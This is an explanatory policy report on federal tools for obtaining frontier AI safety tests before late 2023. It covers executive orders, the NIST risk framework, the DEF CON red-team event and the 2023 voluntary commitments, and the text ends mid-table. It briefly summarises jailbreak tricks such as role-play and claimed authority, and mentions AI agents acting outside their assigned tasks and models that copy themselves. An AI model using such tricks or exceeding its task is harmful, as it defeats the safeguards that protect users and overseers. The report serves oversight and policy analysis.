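# How the US government could obtain safety tests and disclosures from frontier AI developers before late 2023

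## What federal law required of AI developers before October 2023

Until late 2023, no federal statute required developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities or to share their test results with the government. An official who wanted those results could cite a voluntary standard, company promises, and older statutes written for other purposes, especially the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War law on industry and national defense. President Joe Biden combined these in Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023.

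### What the developer knows

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. In 2023 the leading examples were large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce new text. A handful of companies built them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Because the same model can draft a letter, debug software and answer questions about chemistry, it is hard to predict from its intended use what harm it could do. The main worries listed in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) are that such models may soon help terrorists or hostile states to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, spread misinformation tailored to each reader, or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

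To test a model for a dangerous ability, testers start with a harm it could help cause and identify the tasks a person would have to complete to cause that harm. For a biological weapon, they might give the model laboratory problems that usually defeat amateurs, have biologists grade its answers, and compare the grades with those of amateurs using a search engine. For cyberattacks, they might give the model a practice network and count the flaws it finds and exploits. Red-teaming is a more adversarial form of structured testing in which people try to make the model fail or do harm, so that they find its flaws before others do. Because testers want to know the worst the model can do, they often use a version without the public product's refusals.

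Outsiders rarely see the version of a model that the developer runs on its own machines, often months before release, and the developer keeps the record of how that version behaved. When the public product refuses a dangerous question, the person asking cannot tell whether the underlying model could have answered it. Some developers publish the model itself, which lets anyone test it, but only after it is too late to recall.

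The government was also short of people who could have run such tests or interpreted the results. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes "extreme information asymmetries" between developers and policymakers, and cites an estimate that 60 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this gap with a fictional case. A company's own tests indicate that a new model can find serious flaws in the software that contains it. Some employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone there would take them seriously. The case is not evidence about any real firm, but it describes the legal position fairly. Where no duty to report exists, officials learn of a bad result when someone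 inside the company decides to tell them.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Arguments about "mandatory testing" often conflate four legal duties. A duty to test requires the developer to run tests, a duty to report requires it to give the results to the government, usually in confidence, and a duty to publish requires it to make them public. A licence requirement forbids release until an official has approved the model. Federal drug law imposes all four. A manufacturer must run clinical trials, submit the data to the Food and Drug Administration, post the results of many trials in a public registry, and wait for approval before it sells the drug.

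Congress could require testing, reporting, publication or licensing without requiring the others. If the law requires reports but not tests, a firm that has run no tests can comply by reporting nothing, which gives a firm that fears the results a reason not to test. If the law requires tests but not reports, the firm can keep the results to itself. Publication helps customers and independent researchers, but a detailed account of how a model assisted with a pathogen would also help someone who wants to make one, so a good argument for confidential reports does not necessarily justify public ones. Licensing requires a standard for what is safe enough and an official with the power to refuse a licence.

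"Mandatory disclosure" commonly means any legal duty to give information to the government, an auditor or the public. It does not include a duty to test, and even under a strict disclosure law, a developer may not need permission to release a model.

Before October 2023, no federal statute imposed any of the four requirements on frontier models as such. No single text can prove this, so the best evidence is a broad search that found no such statute. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues published a survey of existing federal powers that might support government tracking and licensing of frontier models. They chose to include too much rather than too little, and their list extends to copyright law and the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress wrote every law on the list for something other than frontier AI. If a frontier AI statute had already been in force the previous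 October, they would very likely have found it. They also concluded that existing powers could not sustain a full licensing regime, which they think would almost certainly require new legislation.

AI developers were still subject to laws that applied to businesses generally. For example, the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, so a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests could have faced enforcement action, like any other company that lied about the safety of its products. But this prohibition on deception did not require developers to run safety tests.

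### How federal power reaches a firm

A binding federal demand on a private company usually starts with a statute. Congress can write the duty into the statute itself, with a penalty for breach, but more often it sets the purpose and limits and delegates the details to an agency or the president. The agency can then issue a regulation, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and the regulation binds firms much as the statute does. Guidance, such as frameworks, recommendations and policy statements, is not binding. A prudent firm may follow it closely, but ignoring it does not break the law.

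An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. According to a House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), such orders generally govern the actions of officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly". A president who wants something from a company therefore has to direct an agency to use a power it already holds or one that Congress gave to the president.

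The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, after President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, from the National Constitution Center, quotes Justice Hugo Black's rule that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Court ruled against Truman because neither gave him the power to issue his order.

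In 2023, a presidential order could require an AI developer to hand over its test results only if a statute let the government demand that information from a private firm.

### The AI instruments of 2019 to 2023

By October 2023, presidents and federal agencies had issued many documents about AI. Whether each one regulated developers depends on whom it bound, and the titles can be misleading about this.

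President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019), the first executive order on AI, to keep the United States ahead in the technology. He told agencies to give priority to AI research, to open federal data and computing to researchers, and to train workers. One of the order's principles is to reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" covers "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which on its face excludes private models that the government had not paid for. A closing clause denies any party an enforceable right against the United States, so no citizen could sue to make an agency carry out the order.

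The same order called for a memorandum, due within 180 days, on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and draft rules, issued it about fifteen months late, in November 2020, as *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), or M-21-06. Of the documents from these years, M-21-06 comes closest to addressing disclosure. OMB accepted that agencies might require disclosures about AI, and counted them among the lighter tools, suited to lower risks. But it told agencies to consider first whether existing law was sufficient, and to weigh the harm someone might do with the disclosed information. More generally, M-21-06 said agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and should turn to new regulation only after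 deciding that federal regulation was necessary.

M-21-06 did not cover frontier models, for two reasons. OMB wrote it for "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialized tasks, and frontier models are not specialized. Also, a memorandum to agencies creates no new power over firms. An agency that already supervised medical devices or banks could apply OMB's principles to AI in those areas, but no statute put an agency in charge of general-purpose models.

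In December 2020 Trump signed another order, *Executive Order 13960* (White House, 2020), on the government's own use of AI. It requires agencies to ensure that their AI applications "are regularly tested" against nine principles, including safety, accuracy and transparency, and to shut off or replace those that fail. The duty falls on the agency using the system, even if it bought the system from a contractor. The order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI inside common commercial products, and AI research and development. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center brief that attacks Biden's later order as an overreach, calls both of Trump's orders measured. The contrast is accurate in that neither of Trump's orders required anything of private developers, including companies training frontier models for the general market.

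The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defense act. It organized federal research and standards work, but it placed duties only on the government and did not require developers to run tests or file forms. Its definitions section, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an unofficial copy of the code, provides for a national advisory committee on AI. The section also defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Trump adopted this definition in an order of January 2025.

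The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) did not bind AI developers or federal agencies. The legal notice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* describes it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". When presenting the blueprint, the White House suggested that policymakers could write its measures into law and that parents could use it as a list of questions for school administrators.

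In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department with no power to regulate AI developers, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for voluntary use. In July leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October Biden issued Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

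| Date | Instrument | Whom it bound | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | Federal agencies | Only within the executive branch |
| 17 November 2020 | OMB memorandum M-21-06 | Federal agencies, in how they regulate | Only within the executive branch |
| 3 December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Federal agencies as users of AI, outside defense and intelligence | Only within the executive branch |
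| 1 January 2021 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Federal agencies and advisory bodies | Not against developers, who had no duties under it |
| 4 October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Nobody | No |
| January 2023 | AI RMF | Nobody; firms could choose to adopt it | No |
| July 2023 | Company commitments | The companies that made them, by their own word | Not directly; no statute required companies to keep them |
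| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies and, through the DPA, developers of dual-use foundation models | Yes, as far as the DPA reached, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |

The earlier orders did bind federal agencies, but the agencies often failed to comply. In October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched public records for each of 45 requirements in Trump's two orders and a companion statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent. About half of the agencies had published no inventory of their own AI uses. The researchers attributed these failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They acknowledge that an agency may have acted without saying so publicly, though several of the requirements were to publish something.

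One of those failures bears directly on test results. OMB had told each agency with regulatory powers to post a plan by 17 May 2021 listing its statutory authority over AI, the AI-related information it collected from the firms it regulated, and any legal limits on sharing that information. Together the plans would have shown which agencies could ask which companies for what information. By late 2022, about 88 percent of the agencies that probably owed a plan had not produced one.

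## Planning and judging a safety test with the NIST framework

Before an official asks a developer for safety results, both sides need some idea of what a proper test involves and what would count as a bad result. In 2023 the closest federal guidance was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which describes how a well-run organization finds, measures and handles the risks of an AI system.

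### Congress's instruction to NIST

Congress ordered the framework in section 5301 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added a section on AI to the statute that governs NIST. The text, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence" in collaboration with other public and private bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Congress required NIST to write the framework and update it periodically, but did not require anyone to use it.

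NIST drafted the framework in public. According to the executive summary of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and many smaller meetings, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST also reports that it incorporated the principles that Trump's December 2020 order set for the government's own use of AI. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 25 days after its two-year deadline.

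### What the framework contains

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In the first half of the AI RMF 1.0 it explains how an organization should think about risk, and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
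- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Safety and resilience matter most for a model that might help someone make a weapon. In NIST's definition of safety, taken from an international standard, a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST considers a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, including deliberate misuse.

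Validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for all the other characteristics, can make this danger worse. A model that answers questions about pathogens correctly every time is more reliable than one that makes mistakes, but also more useful to a terrorist. NIST accepts that the characteristics can conflict. It writes that analysis can expose a conflict, but resolving it depends on "the values at play". It leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgment.

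The second half of the document contains the *AI RMF Core*, which divides risk management into four functions. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture that takes risk seriously | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
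| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

A subcategory describes, in one or two sentences, an outcome the organization should achieve. Map 1.5, the fifth subcategory in the first category of Map, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST lets the organization decide how to achieve each outcome. A companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each function, and these are voluntary too.

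NIST expects most users to set up the Govern function first, move on to Map, and then measure or manage what they have found, returning to earlier steps as they learn more. But it also says that the actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps, and that an organization may use only some of the categories and subcategories.

### A worked example: a model that may help with biological weapons

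Suppose a developer plans to release a new general-purpose model in three months, and its staff notice that the model answers questions about laboratory work with viruses unusually well. The developer decides to follow the AI RMF. NIST wrote the subcategories for all kinds of AI systems, so the developer has to work out what each one means for pathogen risks, and often what record would prove that it had achieved the outcome.

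The company starts with the framework's Govern function. Under Govern 2.1, it writes down who runs the tests, who receives the results and whom a tester should call about an alarming one. Under Govern 2.3, its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, which the company could record in a signed document naming the executive who will decide on release. Govern 1.3 ties the amount of risk management to the company's tolerance for risk, so the company could write a rule that any model with a possible mass-casualty use gets the most thorough testing. Govern 4.3 covers testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, so the company writes a procedure for passing on bad results. Its employees would then know whom to call inside the company, but they still wouldn't know whom to call in the government, like the employees in the fictional case from *AI Emergency Preparedness*,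 because none of these four subcategories specifies a government contact.

In the Map function, the company describes the model and the harm it might do. Map 1.1 calls for a document on the model's purposes, its expected users, the settings where they will use it, and its possible good and bad effects. In its introduction to Map, NIST mentions risks from use "beyond intended use", so the document should cover a user who wants help making a weapon as well as the students and programmers the company built the product for.

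The company then records its risk tolerance under Map 1.5. It might write that it will not release a model that enables a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology to complete steps that they could not complete with a search engine. The company will later judge its test results against this statement.

Map 2.3 concerns the scientific quality of the testing, including construct validation, which means showing that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The company records this in a test protocol, where it has to explain why good written answers about virology are evidence that someone reading them could do the lab work. Under Map 5.1 the company documents the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact. For example (the figures are invented), it might put the yearly chance of a successful biological attack at 1 in 10,000 without the model and 2 in 10,000 with it, and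 assume that an attack would kill a million people. The model then adds 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. If the true increase in probability is ten times smaller or larger, the result is 10 or 1,000. The company has very few past attacks to help it choose among these figures, so an honest record would give the range and the reasons for it.

Once an organization has completed Map, NIST expects it to know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The company could stop here, but in this example it decides it needs test results first.

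Under Measure 1.1 of the framework's Measure function, the company chooses its testing methods, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. The record of unmeasured risks is easy to overlook but valuable to an outsider. For example, no responsible company will ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so it never observes that final step directly, and its records should say so. Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors". The record for this step is a list of the assessors with their reports, and because of the "or", every assessor listed may be an employee.

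Under Measure 2.1, the company compiles a technical file containing the questions, the grading instructions, the tools and the exact version of the model. Measure 2.2 also applies if the company runs a trial in which some amateurs use the model and others use only a search engine. The company then needs evidence that it protected the participants and that they resemble the population of concern.

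Measure 2.3 calls for results that hold in conditions similar to those of deployment, which would mean testing the public product with its refusals in place. But because someone may steal the model or bypass its refusals, a careful company also tests the model without refusals and records both results. It can file its attempts to defeat the refusals under Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, together with its protections against theft.

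Under Measure 2.6, the central subcategory, the company should demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which here is the sentence it wrote under Map 1.5. The company records this in a safety report that presents the test results alongside that sentence. Measure 2.13 adds an assessment of the tests themselves, where the company might admit, for example, that its biologists disagreed about how to grade a third of the answers.

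The release decision comes under Manage 1.1, where the organization determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The executive named under Govern 2.3 decides, and a dated memorandum should record the decision, the evidence and any dissent. Manage 1.3 calls for a documented response to each high-priority risk, and NIST's options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The company could mitigate the risk by blocking questions about dangerous pathogens, avoid it by withholding the model, or accept it and release. Transfer hardly applies, since insurance would shift the financial cost of an epidemic without reducing the deaths.

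Manage 1.4 fits the example badly because it covers documenting the remaining risks to the system's buyers and end users, and most victims of a biological attack would be neither. The company would have to go beyond the wording and document the risks to everyone else as well.

If the company releases the model, it has three more records to produce. The first is a shutdown plan, since Manage 2.4 calls for a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This plan works only while the company keeps the model on its own machines. Under Manage 4.1, the company also writes and carries out a plan for monitoring the model in use. Under Manage 4.3, it keeps a log of incidents and tells the relevant people about them.

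An official who can read only three documents from this file should choose the risk tolerance (Map 1.5), the safety report (Measure 2.6) and the decision memorandum (Manage 1.1). They show how much risk the company said it would accept, how much it found and what it did next.

### What the framework leaves to the developer

The company in the example wrote its own risk tolerance, as NIST intended. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organizations should follow any limits that a law, regulator or profession has already set, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist.

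A second company could get the same test results from an equally capable model but have a written tolerance that permits release as long as the model gives little help to a trained virologist. Its model would meet that condition despite helping amateurs a great deal. Both companies would complete Measure 2.6 and could show that they had compared their results with their tolerances, but only the second would release its model. A critic could say that the second company's tolerance was not "reasonable", but NIST provides no figure that would settle the dispute and has no power to rule on it.

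NIST comes closest to setting a pass mark in a passage on priorities. It says there that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risks. Read plainly, this means a developer should not release a model that would give real help with a biological weapon. But the passage is in the explanatory half of the document, outside the 72 subcategories. The corresponding outcome in the Core, Manage 1.1, is only that someone makes a determination. NIST also gives no test for when a catastrophic risk is present, so the developer decides that too.

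The framework also contains no method for testing dangerous abilities. None of its 72 subcategories mentions weapons, biology or cyberattacks. One developer could give its model fifty multiple-choice questions while another ran a trial with hundreds of amateurs over several months, and both could document their work under Measure 2.1. NIST explained that experts had not reached consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, that people can oversimplify or game a metric, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in the real world. Executive Order 14110 later directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, which was meant to fill part of this gap.

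The Core includes some guidance on disclosure. Govern 4.2 calls for teams to document the risks and potential impacts of their technology and "communicate about the impacts more broadly". Manage 4.3 calls for telling "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" about incidents and errors. NIST uses "AI actors" for the people and organizations that play an active part in a system's life, such as those who build, deploy or operate it. Neither subcategory names a government office, sets a deadline or specifies which results to share, and companies may choose not to follow them. A government might impose legal duties to test, report, publish and obtain a licence. The AI RMF creates none of these duties, though it recommends testing and addresses reporting and publication in general terms.

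### Is a framework without a pass mark worth having?

NIST had good reasons for this design. It was writing for hospitals, banks, software startups and government departments as well as frontier developers, and described the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". No single limit on risk could suit a program that reads X-rays, one that sorts job applications and one that answers any question. A numerical limit chosen in January 2023 would also have rested on the poor measurement methods that NIST had just described, and developers would soon have learned to meet it without making their models safer. Congress had also asked for a voluntary document, so NIST needed companies to want to use it, and the long consultation helped with that.

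The AI RMF works best where someone else sets the limit on acceptable risk. A maker of medical devices can use it to organize testing and take its risk criteria from the regulator that approves the device. Frontier models had no such regulator, so a developer had to set its own limit on how much help its model could give with biological weapons, while competing with other companies to release first.

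It is fair to object that a company can follow the framework and still release a dangerous model, if it sets a generous risk tolerance or documents a weak test well. NIST partly conceded this. It wrote that where people have not resolved how to specify a risk tolerance, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". It also warned that using the AI RMF alone will not provide the right incentives, which have to come from the organization's own leadership.

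One can reply that such a company has at least named the responsible executive, written down the risk it was willing to take and recorded what its testers found. If the model later does harm, investigators and courts can use these records, and that prospect may make the executive more careful. Voluntary standards do sometimes gain influence with regulators and courts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that another voluntary NIST document, a draft on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

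But this helps prevent a biological weapon only if someone outside the company can read the file before release, and the AI RMF gives nobody that right. A company that worries about future lawsuits also has a reason to record little. So the objection holds for frontier models. The framework is still useful, because an official with the power to demand records could use it as a list of what to demand. Officials lack that power, and they also lack a limit on risk that someone other than the developer has set.

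### Profiles for general-purpose models

NIST expected users to adapt the framework through profiles, which apply its functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile for frontier models could therefore provide much of what the company in the worked example had to invent.

Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile for general-purpose AI systems and foundation models in November 2023. They took the outcomes in the Core and added guidance on what the developer of a very capable model should do to achieve them. Under Map 1.5, for example, they advise developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and check them when making go/no-go decisions. This improves on the bare instruction to determine a risk tolerance. But the Berkeley researchers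 had even less power over developers than NIST did, and a developer could ignore the profile or choose a threshold that its model was sure to meet.

NIST wrote its own version after Executive Order 14110 directed it to produce guidance on generative AI, which creates text, images and other content. It released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, also known as AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organizations identify the risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions suited to their own "goals and priorities". One of the risks is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a NIST document on AI risk now covers the danger in the worked example. The actions are still suggestions, and each organization still decides which ones suit its goals. NIST still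 listed the profile on its website in 2026, after Trump had revoked the order, because the profile is voluntary guidance that NIST could have written without an order.

### Who uses it

The evidence on adoption is thin. NIST describes the framework as "exceptionally well-received" and states that public and private organizations in the US and abroad are adopting it or building it into their practices. But NIST is judging its own work, and it doesn't say how many organizations have done so. News From The States reported that Bhavin Shah, the head of the AI company Moveworks, told the House Oversight Committee that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and contained many recommendations that his company followed. Moveworks is a startup, so his remark is weak evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

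Better surveys would still have to define what counts as using the AI RMF, because NIST lets users select among the subcategories. A company can truthfully claim to use the framework whether it applies five of them or all 72. An official who hears this claim from a developer should ask which subcategories it applied to which model, and whether it will share the records.

Some members of Congress have tried to make the framework compulsory for federal agencies. Representative Ted Lieu's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, in a text dated 3 March 2026, would require them to use it for their own AI. The bill suggests that agencies had no general legal duty to use the framework, and that it was still optional for much of the government more than three years after publication.

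### Revision in 2025 and 2026

NIST planned from the start to revise the framework. It called the document "living", numbered versions so that 1.1 would mark a minor revision and 2.0 a major one, and promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

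These deletions would barely affect a test for biological weapons. Of the three subjects, only diversity, equity and inclusion appears by name in the Core, chiefly in Govern 3, on the workforce, and Map 1.2, on the people who establish the system's context. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training, which NIST might decide counts as a reference to climate change. The instruction doesn't cover the subcategories on risk tolerance, safety testing and the decision to proceed. Still, the episode shows that a president can have the framework rewritten without Congress. This would matter more if a statute relied on the framework. The Senate's *Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), a bill on AI standards and testing, defined the framework as its "most recently updated version", so any change by NIST would have carried over into the law.

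In 2026 NIST's website still offered version 1.0 of the framework for download, with a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* still listed the framework after an update on 30 September. The page's title reflects the Trump administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, as MeriTalk explains in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

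Meanwhile NIST has added more specialized documents to supplement the old text. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, for operators that use AI rather than developers that train it. It also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation. MeriTalk reports that these plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants.

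In 2023 NIST also brought together more than 280 organizations in a consortium to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, work that is directly relevant to the missing test methods. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the reorganized consortium has one task group that shares approaches to measuring chemical and biological risks and another that writes standard templates for documenting models and their tests. If developers adopted such templates, officials could compare different companies' test files, which the AI RMF alone does not make possible.

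On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The company in the worked example needed to measure uplift before it could apply its own tolerance. The draft came from the NIST center known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

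## Getting tests and results by agreement

Officials in 2023 were free to ask developers for their test results. The DPA already let the president demand information from companies, but the White House relied on requests until Biden used the act on AI developers in his October executive order. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By mid-September, the White House had secured a public test of several companies' models and written promises from fifteen companies. Both Biden and Trump have used the same method since.

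### The public test at DEF CON

On 4 May the White House (2023) announced that leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would let the public test their models in August at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized the test. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, built the platform. The White House's science office helped design the event, and Mislove (2023), an official there, wrote that the organizers based it on the risks in the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

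Participants chose a challenge and tried to complete it by typing messages to a model. KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* (2023) describes one challenge in which the player had to make a chatbot reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. They had more than 17,000 conversations with eight models and sent more than 165,000 messages, or about ten per conversation, according to the organizers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

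The organizers published their findings in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary. The most successful tricks resembled ordinary use. Players asked a model to play a role or write a story, or they spoke as if they were authorities on a subject, in which case the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. Ordinary users could do the same by accident, because people tell chatbots about their lives and opinions. The organizers also found that the models mostly answered aggressive messages in kind, and in a few cases calmed the conversation, but did not radicalize the users who wrote them.

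The event was of little use to an official who wanted to know whether a particular model was dangerous. The organizers sorted the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, with no category for biological weapons. They did not label the data by company, and the models were not comparable anyway, because some were research models with little safety training and others were products with extra layers of protection. The report also came out months after the event. Its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models it covered, although the authors state that they worked independently.

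The event showed that developers would let strangers attack their closed models if the White House asked. Mislove argued that it helped create a norm of continuous outside testing. That may be true, but a weekend contest could not replace months of work by specialists with pre-release access to a model.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On 12 September Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

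The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover any model the public could use that summer. The White House did not explain how to measure overall power, or whether the frontier would move as companies released better models. If it moved, a company could match its rival's best model without these commitments covering the new model. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This suited companies such as Adobe and IBM, whose next model might be their best and still be weaker than GPT-4.

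Four of the eight commitments bear on safety results.

The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with independent experts, for all major public releases of models within scope. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The September text limits this list to what is "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither text sets a minimum amount of testing, defines an independent expert or specifies what result should stop a release. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes testing before release, but the commitment only implies this. Because the commitment concerns public releases, a company could use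 an untested model internally for months without violating it.

**Information sharing.** In the heading of this commitment, the companies agree to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments about dangerous capabilities. In the text below it, they promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, such as the AI RMF. The forum "can" help them share information about risks, and they will engage with governments "as appropriate". No company promised to send a specific result to a specific office by a set date.

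**Weight security.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, to store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and to run a program for detecting insiders who might steal them. Precautions that would stop a dishonest employee might not stop a foreign intelligence service, and the White House did not specify which the companies had to resist or arrange for anyone to check their precautions.

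**Public reporting.** For each significant new public release within scope, the companies promised to publish a report on the model's capabilities and limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They would include tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as it was "responsible" to disclose them. Some exception for dangerous details is necessary, but each company decides what is responsible, and none promised to give the government what it withheld from the public. The White House's introduction to the July text, however, described a duty to make the results of safety assessments public, without any exception.

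The other four commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

### What could make a promise bind

The commitments carried no penalty, but a company could still have reasons to keep them, including its reputation. The companies had made their promises at the White House, and OpenAI published the full July text on its website. If customers, employees and the press found out that a company had broken such a promise, it would be embarrassed.

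Government contracts were another reason to sign the commitments. The federal government buys software and cloud computing on a large scale, and several signatories already sold to it. A company that wants a contract has reason to please the administration, even if nobody mentions the commitments during contract negotiations.

Companies also had to consider what would happen if they refused. The White House described the July commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September it said it was developing an executive order. A company could hope that cooperating would make the coming rules lighter, or at least that officials would listen to it when they wrote them. This motive weakens when a company stops expecting rules.

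Finally, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims, and a broken public promise could count as one. But the promise would have to be specific, because it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" something.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most thorough check was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on each one. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used evidence up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole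 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. The highest scores were OpenAI's 83 percent, Anthropic's 80, Google's 77 and Microsoft's 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, had the lowest, at 13. Scores varied widely between indicators, and companies scored poorly on the ones that matter most to an official looking for safety results.

| What the company showed in public documents | Companies, out of 16 |
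|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Uses external red-teamers | 8 |
| Does internal red-teaming | 7 |
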